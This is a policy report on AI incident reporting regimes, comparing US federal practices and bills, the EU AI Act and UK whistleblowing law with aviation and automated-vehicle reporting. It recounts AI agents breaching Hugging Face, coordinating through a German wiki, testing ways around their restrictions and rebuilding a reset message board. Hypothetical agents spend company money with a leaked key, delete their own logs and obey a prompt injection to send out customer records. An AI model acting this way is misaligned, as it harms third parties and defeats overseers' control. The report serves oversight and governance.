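The most detailed federal document so far is a voluntary set of ten key practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published it on October 16 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defense agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies define a control incident to include significant uninstructed actions, even if they do no harm. The definition covers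 implicit limits as well as written ones, so an operator may still have an incident if an agent does something obviously unacceptable that the operator forgot to forbid.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies treat an agent as instructed if it obeys commands that an attacker hid in a webpage (a technique called prompt injection), or if somebody deliberately trained the model with a hidden backdoor.

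Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair billing software in a test. The agent finds a working payment key that an engineer left behind by mistake, and it sends $40 of the company's money to a real supplier to see whether its repair works. Nobody told it to spend real money, and the operator plainly expected it not to. Under these definitions, this is probably a control incident, even though the engineer's mistake made it possible. The agencies list unauthorized financial transactions and the exploitation of human error among their examples, so the main doubt is whether $40 is "significant". If the key had expired and the payment had failed, the event would probably be a near miss.

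In the second event, a customer service agent opens an email with hidden instructions to send a file of 10,000 customer records to an outside address, and it sends the file. This does far more damage than the first event, but it is an ordinary cybersecurity incident because an adversary directed it. The company should look to data breach laws and any duty to report to CISA. If the agent then deleted its own logs without being instructed to, the deletion could be a separate control incident. An investigator can tell which actions the adversary directed only by reading both the email and the agent's records.

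The practices therefore emphasize evidence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should preserve the model's weights and earlier saved versions, the test environment, network logs, and actions that the agent attempted but the system blocked. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. To find the cause, operators should reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning, check whether similar agents did the same, and have humans verify the key facts. They should also cross-check those facts with models from a different family, which addresses the problem METR and Redwood faced when GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed an attack in which it had taken part.

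Before restarting, operators should test whether the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, they should be careful that the recovery doesn't teach the model to hide such behavior better.

The practices ask for several kinds of reporting that SB 53 does not require. Operators should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. After meeting their legal duties, operators should voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI center and the NSA's AI security center, including why the agent acted as it did. They should also tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible. The voluntary reports have no fixed deadline, and there is no penalty for ignoring the practices. However, National Law Review expects the practices to become a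 benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, in which case a developer that ignored them might have to explain why in a lawsuit.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that NIST's document addresses developers and overlooks the organizations their agents break into. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His complaint is partly unfair, because the document does ask developers to notify victims. But it gives victims little advice on detecting an intruding agent. His company sells security products that might benefit from such advice.

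He also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. I think the agencies were right to separate an agent that follows a criminal's orders from one that departs from its instructions on its own, because the remedies differ. The excluded cases still need to be covered elsewhere. NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response, possibly with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

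### Reports as national security secrets

The national-security case for incident reporting begins with incidents that need a government response but cannot safely be made public immediately. If a model can break into water utilities, officials have to warn the utilities and help them fix the software before criminals learn of the weakness. A security agency has cleared staff, secure systems and intelligence about who might try to exploit the weakness, while a state emergency office or legislative committee usually has none of these.

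Alejandro Ortega argues for a mandatory system of this kind in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). He compares frontier AI with civil nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where the government already requires reports. Before deploying a system, developers would prepare a case that it does not threaten national security. After deployment, they would notify an agency of incidents and revise their safety procedures with the agency's involvement. The last step matters because a report achieves little if nobody can require a fix. But his system covers incidents after deployment, so it would largely have missed the Hugging Face breach, which came mostly from an unreleased model.

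Security agencies may keep what they learn to themselves. The director of national intelligence leads the administration's task force, a Pentagon official is designing its reporting process, and the NSA is one of two recipients of voluntary reports. Officials at these agencies routinely classify information and may face no penalty for classifying too much. The military also uses AI, so it could have to handle reports about tools it depends on.

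| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Federal key practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Four kinds of incident, three without harm | Control incidents and near misses |
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours | None |
| Recipient | Commerce | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | NIST and the NSA |
| What Congress gets | Notice to ten officials | Annual totals, and copies of emergency orders | No required notice |
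| Maximum fine | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | None |

Moran's bill keeps the reports in a civilian department and guarantees that ten members of Congress hear of the most serious ones. Those ten are fewer than 2% of the 535 members, and they don't include the chairs of either Judiciary committee or of the Senate HELP Committee, which has the AI Whistleblower Protection Act before it. The bill also exempts the reports from federal, state and local public records laws and does not require even an annual public total. A senator outside the ten who was drafting a bill on AI testing might never learn that a developer had reported a failure her bill was meant to prevent.

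An incident can be disclosed even if its details must stay secret. For emergency orders, the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send committees an account that is unclassified as far as practicable, with the rest in a classified annex. This is a sensible rule, and Congress could extend it to incident reports. In the water utility example, every member of the relevant committees could then learn that an unreleased model from a named developer had crossed a dangerous threshold in cyberattacks, and when the developer found out. The names of the vulnerable software and the method of attack would stay in the annex.

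## The EU AI Act and the United Kingdom's whistleblowing consultation

The European Union already has the kind of mandatory reporting system that the two House bills would create. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers that don't report, and EU whistleblower law began to protect people who reveal breaches of the Act. The United Kingdom has no comparable duty for AI developers, but its government is consulting on whether its whistleblower law covers dangers from AI.

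### Articles 55 and 73

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider, usually its developer, must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could penalise providers for breaching it.

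Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients or screens job applicants. Providers must report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Under draft Commission guidance, summarized in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a provider that doesn't know where an incident happened goes by the business location of the organization using the system. Hennis (2026) notes in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that this organization must also report, first to the provider and then to the authority.

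In practice, companies do not yet have to report under Article 73. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, moved the rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws take effect on August 2, 2028.

Both articles use the Act's definition of a serious incident, in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

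- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough, and so is serious damage to property that injures nobody. Near misses do not count.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with Article 55. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, to the incidents listed in the Act's definition. If a foreign government stole a developer's weights, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office. California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury.

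| Type of harm | Article 55, under the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

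The Code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, and those in Article 73 run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Like California's deadlines, they do not shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. But the Code requires much more than SB 53 after that. A developer must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of its resolution.

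Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the Code's signatories. Meta did not sign. It must still report without undue delay, but it has not agreed to do so within a fixed number of days.

Suppose that in March 2028 a hospital uses triage software built on a large general-purpose model. The software ranks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent, and he dies. The hospital tells the software company on March 3, so the company must report to the national authority by March 13. If the model's developer learns on March 20 that its model was involved, it must report to the AI Office by March 30. None of the three American state laws would require the software company to report, because it did not train a frontier model. The EU will therefore receive reports from some of the firms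 that Matias and Zhang say New York leaves out, but only if they use AI for a purpose on the high-risk list.

### OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face

A Commission official said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed it of their incidents "bilaterally" before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach and announced it on July 21, so the Commission probably learned of this about a day before the public at most. That was still earlier than officials in California, who learned of the breach from the announcement.

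Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats the notice as an incident report to the AI Office under the Act. If it was one, OpenAI easily met the Code's five-day deadline, which would have been July 25. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the notice or its exact legal basis.

The European Parliament had no automatic right to see any incident report sent to the AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act applies the Act's confidentiality rules to what developers submit and does not require the AI Office to pass reports on to legislators. Members of Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, but they need to know enough about an incident to ask. They could learn about the breach itself from Hugging Face's public disclosures and OpenAI's later public reports.

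### Whether the Act covers a failed test

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI probably had no duty under the EU AI Act to report the breach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

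However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI had already released Sol in Europe, so the company had a duty to report serious incidents involving that model. Sol can have run only a small share of the agents, but this is still the better argument for a duty in this case, because a test of a model that customers already use is not a pre-release test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

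An attack by unreleased models alone would be harder to bring under the Act. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial that gathers data outside a laboratory. This suggests a planned trial, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly.

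European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the AI Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

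Regnier's reading would give the public better protection, but the lawmakers' reading is closer to the text. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or guidance, how developers should report incidents that occur in testing before release. That would help companies willing to report. But guidance can't create a duty that the Act excludes, so if the lawmakers are right, the EU would have to amend the law to make unwilling companies report.

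### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's conduct after the breach suggests that the system depends heavily on a developer's judgment of what is serious. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a dormant German wiki to store results and pass messages to one another. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Some agents also tested ways around their own restrictions and tried to exploit flaws in the site.

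Hennis concludes that the wiki incident meets none of the four outcomes in the Act's definition. Nobody died, and posts on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property. This is his reading rather than a regulator's, but it follows the text closely. Küsters describes an earlier warning, when OpenAI found and reset a message board that its agents had built inside the company's systems, and a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Under the same reading, OpenAI would not have had to report that either.

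OpenAI filed a report on the wiki, and Regnier confirmed on September 7 that the Commission had received it. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but a named spokesperson's confirmation is stronger evidence. Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI publicly admitted the incident only on September 5, after Reuters reported on it, though its officials had reportedly known for weeks. Without the report's date, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission heard about the wiki from OpenAI or from the press.

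OpenAI sent no formal report about a third incident. Independent researchers said in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission told Euractiv it knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly, but the company's filing about the wiki suggests otherwise, unless it filed only because the story was already public.

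### Confidentiality and GovAI's criticism

GovAI criticizes the EU's system for not requiring independent investigations of incidents, or requiring developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The Code's analysis of causes only partly answers the first criticism, because the developer writes it. A company could leave out that a manager ignored a warning, much as OpenAI kept its own safeguards outside the scope of METR and Redwood's inquiry. If the AI Office does not pass on the lessons, another developer may repeat the mistake.

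As in the American systems, there are good reasons to keep the reports themselves confidential, because they can contain trade secrets, help attackers and expose a candid developer to lawsuits. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Act contains no general safe harbor, so the agency that receives a candid report can also fine the company that wrote it.

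None of this justifies withholding the date of the wiki report. Publishing it would reveal no trade secret and help no attacker, and would let anyone judge whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay. The AI Office could also give other developers a short account of the cause once the company responsible had fixed it, leaving out the company's name if necessary. GovAI's second criticism is therefore easier to meet than its first, because meeting the first would require investigators with access to a company's staff and records.

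### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the law firm WSGR. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. These interviews might produce information from engineers who would never volunteer it.

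The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of high-risk systems that fail to report face the same maximum, according to Latham & Watkins. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, while California's maximum for an unreported incident is $1 million. The Commission can also fine companies for giving it incomplete information, according to The Next Web.

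The Commission began by asking for information. By September 1, EFE reported, it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers on subjects ranging from copyright to cybersecurity. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their agents' attacks. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in its first requests to the most advanced developers, the Commission asked whether their models ran in environments the models could not break out of.

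These requests show why a mandatory report is more useful when the recipient can follow it up. Cal OES, by contrast, has no power to demand the documents that a company leaves out. However, the Commission has told legislators and the public little about the answers it received, and Regnier declined to give details. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that it is not publicly known whether the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were simple requests or formal decisions. As of mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty in either case.

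Ten weeks was too soon to expect a fine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The AI Office has about 125 employees, far more than New York's new office but few for supervising companies around the world. Benifei says the staffing is nowhere near enough. The Commission can also have trouble using its powers against American companies. It took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, after the US government issued export control orders.

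### What changed for whistleblowers on August 2

The AI Office depends on developers to notice and report incidents, so it also needs to hear from their employees. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The protection took effect on August 2, 2026. Each member country implements the directive through its own law, so procedures vary.

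The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they must have learned of the breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. An outside researcher with no working relationship to the developer gets no protection from retaliation. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, but the right to complain does not protect them from a lawsuit.

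Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower what they have done about it within three months. A whistleblower may use this channel first or go straight to an outside authority. Whistleblowers who go public are normally protected only if they have already reported to an authority and received no appropriate response in time. They are protected without first reporting to an authority if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that such a report would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

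This is the first law described here that clearly protects some warnings made through the press. That protection is close to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to tolerate public disclosure after other channels had failed. But the law does not name legislators as recipients of reports. An engineer who privately briefs a member of the European Parliament might be neither reporting to a competent authority nor going public, and so might have less protection than one who talks to a newspaper.

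The directive also reverses the burden of proof. If someone reports a breach and then loses their job, a court presumes that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons. The pending American bill would require the employee to show a connection before the burden shifted.

The directive covers only breaches of EU law, but ignoring a grave danger that no other law forbids may still be a breach, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The contractor in the earlier example found that an unreleased model helped with a dangerous pathogen, and her manager scheduled the release anyway. If she worked in Paris, she could report the company for failing to reduce that risk, even if a staffing agency paid her. The directive also treats a disclosure that meets its conditions as lawful even if it reveals trade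 secrets, which would settle the question that the American bill leaves open. The directive would not excuse her if she had hacked into the company's files to get her evidence.

Her position would be weaker if the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to the unreleased model, though she would need only reasonable grounds to think it did. It would be weaker still if she worked in San Francisco, because an American court would probably apply American law to a dispute over her contract. European protection therefore matters most for people who work in Europe, including those at American developers' offices there.

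The AI Office has had a whistleblower tool since November 2025. It lets people with inside knowledge of a general-purpose model's developer send information confidentially to the AI Office, without going through the company or a national authority. AP reports that a separate tool lets users of AI products raise complaints. No public figures show how many people have used the whistleblower tool, how quickly the AI Office responds, or whether a tip has led to an investigation. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, so early use may be weak evidence of how well the tool works now.

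### Britain asks whether its categories fit AI

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects whistleblowers in every industry. It applies to workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows a type of wrongdoing listed in the Act. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) explains that the government is asking whether this list covers risks from AI to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure.

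The existing list already covers much of this, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage, and danger to any individual's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal or catastrophic, so the engineer who expected 49 deaths would not be denied protection because the number was too low. The events can also happen abroad, according to *What someone can whistleblow about*, a guide from Acas, Britain's workplace advice service. This could help an engineer in London who learns that colleagues in California skipped a safety test.

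The probability requirement is a harder problem. The wrongdoing must have happened, be happening, or be "likely" to happen, and in *Kraus v Penna plc* the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A safety engineer may believe that a release has a 5% chance of contributing to thousands of deaths. That risk is serious, but the deaths are unlikely, so a tribunal might decide that her report did not meet the test. Adding AI or national security to the list of wrongdoing would not help her if the new category also used the word "likely". Parliament could instead protect reports of a substantial risk of serious harm.

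The government is also asking who should qualify for protection. Employees, agency workers, trainees and some contractors already do. It is considering adding volunteers, charity trustees, non-executive directors, more job applicants and certain self-employed people. Ministers would look at how likely each group is to see wrongdoing, how exposed it is to retaliation, and whether it has another way to report. They doubt that volunteers meet these tests, but see a stronger case for some of the self-employed. A freelancer who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities sees what the public would want to know, and a developer can end her contract without dismissing her.

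A worker currently needs stronger grounds to go to a regulator than to tell a manager. To report internally, she only has to reasonably believe that her information shows wrongdoing. If she reports to a *prescribed person*, an official body on a government list, she must also reasonably believe that the information and any allegation are "substantially true", according to the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*. The government wants to know whether this extra requirement deters people.

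Suppose an engineer finds gaps in a model's logs and suspects that the model deleted the entries. She can tell her manager at once. Before telling a regulator, she has to decide whether she believes the allegation or only suspects it, and the company holds the evidence she would need to decide. Requiring belief saves regulators from sorting through rumors and companies from investigations based on them. But regulators can check an allegation far more easily than she can, so reasonable suspicion should be enough for a confidential report to a regulator. A higher standard makes more sense for disclosures to the press, because a false accusation is hard to undo once it is public.

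A worker might also struggle to find the right regulator. Government research summarized in Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* found that the UK's list of prescribed persons has more than 90 entries, but none specifically for technology. The Health and Safety Executive might accept a report about danger to the public. Members of the House of Commons are also on the list, so legislators can receive reports directly, but only on matters that another listed body covers. If no listed body covers a particular AI risk, a worker who reports it to her MP may lose protection as well.

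Campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower to receive disclosures and direct them to the right body. The government's initial view is that this is unnecessary, and it suggests an AI-assisted tool for finding the right prescribed person instead. That tool would not help an AI engineer much if no prescribed person covered AI. Naming one would be a small change, and it could give the engineer a regulator and an MP to go to.

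The consultation also asks whether all public employers, and private ones with at least 50 employees, should have to set up whistleblowing procedures or face civil penalties. A proposed reward scheme at the Serious Fraud Office would cover only economic crime, so it would not reward someone for revealing a dangerous model. The consultation closes on January 8, 2027.

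## Existing reporting systems in aviation, road vehicles and AI

Most AI reporting laws are too new to judge, but older reporting systems have track records. American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976, and companies have had to report certain crashes of automated cars to the US government since 2021. There are also several voluntary systems for reporting AI incidents, but they depend mostly on the press or on companies' goodwill.

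### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the investigation revealed a lack of information sharing across the aviation system. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

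The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so pilots had good reason not to confess to it. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes his own report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter restricted airspace, when the instruction was to remain clear of it, and he briefly flew through a corner. Nothing else happened. ASRS handles a report like this in five steps:

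1. The pilot sends the report to NASA within ten days.
2. NASA's analysts, who include pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, read it and may phone the pilot for more detail.
3. NASA removes the pilot's name and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. It date-stamps the slip that carries the name and returns it to the pilot.
4. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, such as from radar records, it can still find that the pilot broke the rule. But the pilot can produce the stamped slip, and the FAA then waives the fine or suspension.
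5. NASA warns the FAA or others about any hazard the report reveals, and publishes lessons for all pilots in a monthly bulletin.

NASA lists four conditions for the waiver. The violation must be inadvertent, the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years, the report must arrive within the ten days, and the event must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one to ASRS, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached.

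AOPA observes that pilots often file mainly to get the waiver. AI engineers have no equivalent. Representative Moran's bill would shield a company that reports, but an engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet would gain nothing by admitting it and might lose her job. Most AI engineers don't need a license that a regulator could suspend, so an AI version of the waiver would have to protect them from their employers.

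### What two million reports have produced

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to *CALLBACK*, NASA's bulletin for pilots. NASA welcomes reports of hazards as well as events such as close calls and violations, according to Hooey (2021) in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

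It is harder to show how many accidents these reports have prevented. An early NASA study, *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (Billings and Cheaney, 1981), found that more than 70% of reports from the first five years involved a failure to pass on information, as Accascina's did. Airlines were then starting to train crews to question one another and confirm instructions. The research behind that training included NASA's analysis of incident reports, but also simulator experiments and accident investigations, so the training can't be attributed to ASRS alone. According to research cited by Wei and Heim, the system provided regular feedback on hazards and information that no other source did.

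Experts have to read the reports. An older article from InvestigateWest describes a team of about ten part-time specialists who reviewed every report within three days, on a budget that had been flat since 1997. At the 2023 volume of 408 reports per working day, each member of a team that size would have to read about 40 a day. An AI agency would need fewer readers if it received fewer reports, but an AI agent's logs take far longer to read than a pilot's account of a missed radio call.

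An attempt to copy ASRS for railroads mostly failed. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of 800 US railroads took part. Some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, so a trusted recipient is not enough by itself to make a reporting system succeed.

A difference in who can report may help explain the result. NASA describes the rail system as operating under agreements between the Federal Railroad Administration and individual railroads. Rail workers can therefore use it only if their employer has signed an agreement, whereas any pilot can report to NASA. If AI developers had to join a system before their staff could use it, engineers at the least cooperative companies would be left out.

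Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Fierce competition discourages developers from sharing what they know, and unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, are almost absent among AI engineers. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 follows one part of the model by sending reports to NIST, which doesn't regulate developers, but it offers nothing like the pilots' waiver.

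### Crash reports for automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began requiring incident reports in June 2021. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which can drive without constant human supervision, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

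Under the original rules, a company had to report a crash on a public road if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash met at least one of these conditions:

- It killed someone or sent someone to hospital.
- It set off an air bag.
- A vehicle had to be towed away.
- It involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

This trigger leaves little room for argument. The company does not have to decide whether its software caused the crash, and it must report even if the software handed control back to the driver a few seconds before impact. By contrast, SB 53's deception clause requires a developer to judge whether its model's behavior materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

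Companies originally had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update after ten days. Operators of automated driving systems reported less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA relaxed these rules in June 2025. Companies got five days to report serious crashes, driver-assistance crashes no longer had to be reported just because a vehicle was towed, and less serious crashes of automated driving systems had to be reported only if they caused more than $1,000 in property damage. A fall in reports after that date could therefore be due to the new rules rather than safer cars.

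NHTSA publishes a record of each crash with the manufacturer's name, although companies can ask it to withhold some details, including the written description of what happened. Legislators can therefore look up individual crashes involving a particular company's vehicles. For AI incidents, legislators in California may get only an anonymized annual total.

The reports also led NHTSA to open an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024. It had identified four reported crashes in which the company's self-driving software was on in sun glare, fog or other poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Each crash might have looked like an isolated accident without reports of the other three.

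The order still depends on what companies choose to report. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

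Carmakers had exploited vaguer rules before. Wei and Heim describe earlier NHTSA investigations in which manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers. One insisted that a problem was unrelated to safety and later recalled cars because of it.

### Crashes without miles

NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. This did not show that Tesla's software was more dangerous than its rivals', because Tesla had many more cars using such systems and its cars sent crash data automatically, while other manufacturers often depended on owners to report crashes.

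To compare companies fairly, legislators need to divide crashes by miles driven. Suppose one company's automated cars have 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another's have 15 in 1.5 million miles. A legislator who looked only at the number of reports would investigate the first company, which has four times as many crashes. But its cars are safer, with 3 crashes per million miles compared with 10 for the second company.

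The order does not require companies to report their mileage. Some publish it anyway, and Waymo's researchers have used 56.7 million miles of its driving to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a company that doesn't publish its mileage. They also need to know where the cars drove, because a car has more chances to hit someone in a mile of crowded city driving than in a mile on an empty highway.

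For AI agents, the missing denominator for calculating an incident rate is how much work the agents did in conditions where they could have caused an incident. A count of sessions with internet access would be a reasonable start. If one developer reported 80 incidents in 400 million such sessions and another reported 4 in 2 million, the first would have 0.2 incidents per million sessions and the second 2.

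Developers would also have to report how many sessions they had checked. A car crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle, but an agent's intrusion may leave only a log that nobody has read. If one developer found 10 incidents in a random 1% of its sessions, it probably had about 1,000 in total. A developer that found 50 in all its sessions would look five times worse in a simple count.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents. These numbers can't be used to compare the two companies, because one is a count of records and the other a count of incidents. California and New York don't require developers to include a denominator in their incident reports either, so officials should be careful about ranking developers by those reports.

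### How common near misses are

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of them did not rely solely on independent databases for reporting. Regulators usually ran the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory power generally ran voluntary ones, which were aimed at learning.

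The strongest evidence that reporting mandates change behavior comes from data breach laws. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that when states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security because they expected to have to report breaches.

Wei and Heim also cite an estimate from a 2001 review of patient safety by Shojania and colleagues that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. In 2000, Barach and Small gave a range of 3 to 300 in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, famously claimed that for each major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Later researchers could not find his records to check the ratio, and it is uncertain whether the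 medical figure comes from him.

A range of 3 to 300 near misses per harmful incident is too wide for planning. If ten AI incidents caused harm in a year, an agency might have to prepare for anywhere from 30 to 3,000 near misses.

The ratio also depends on what counts as harm. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, staff reported more than 82 harmless incidents for each one that caused major harm, but between four and five for each one that caused any harm. What staff reported may also differ from what happened.

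These figures support the general claim that harmless events outnumber serious ones, but nobody has measured the ratio for AI agents. In a single test, agents could make thousands of blocked attempts to reach a forbidden website. Lawmakers should treat 300 to 1 as a rough guess from other fields.

### When more reports are good news

Reports can increase while danger falls if a larger share of incidents is reported. Researchers estimated that reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to Wei and Heim. Suppose crews report 40% of 1,000 collisions in one year and 91% of 800 collisions a few years later. The number of reports rises by 82%, from 400 to 728, even though collisions have fallen by 20%.

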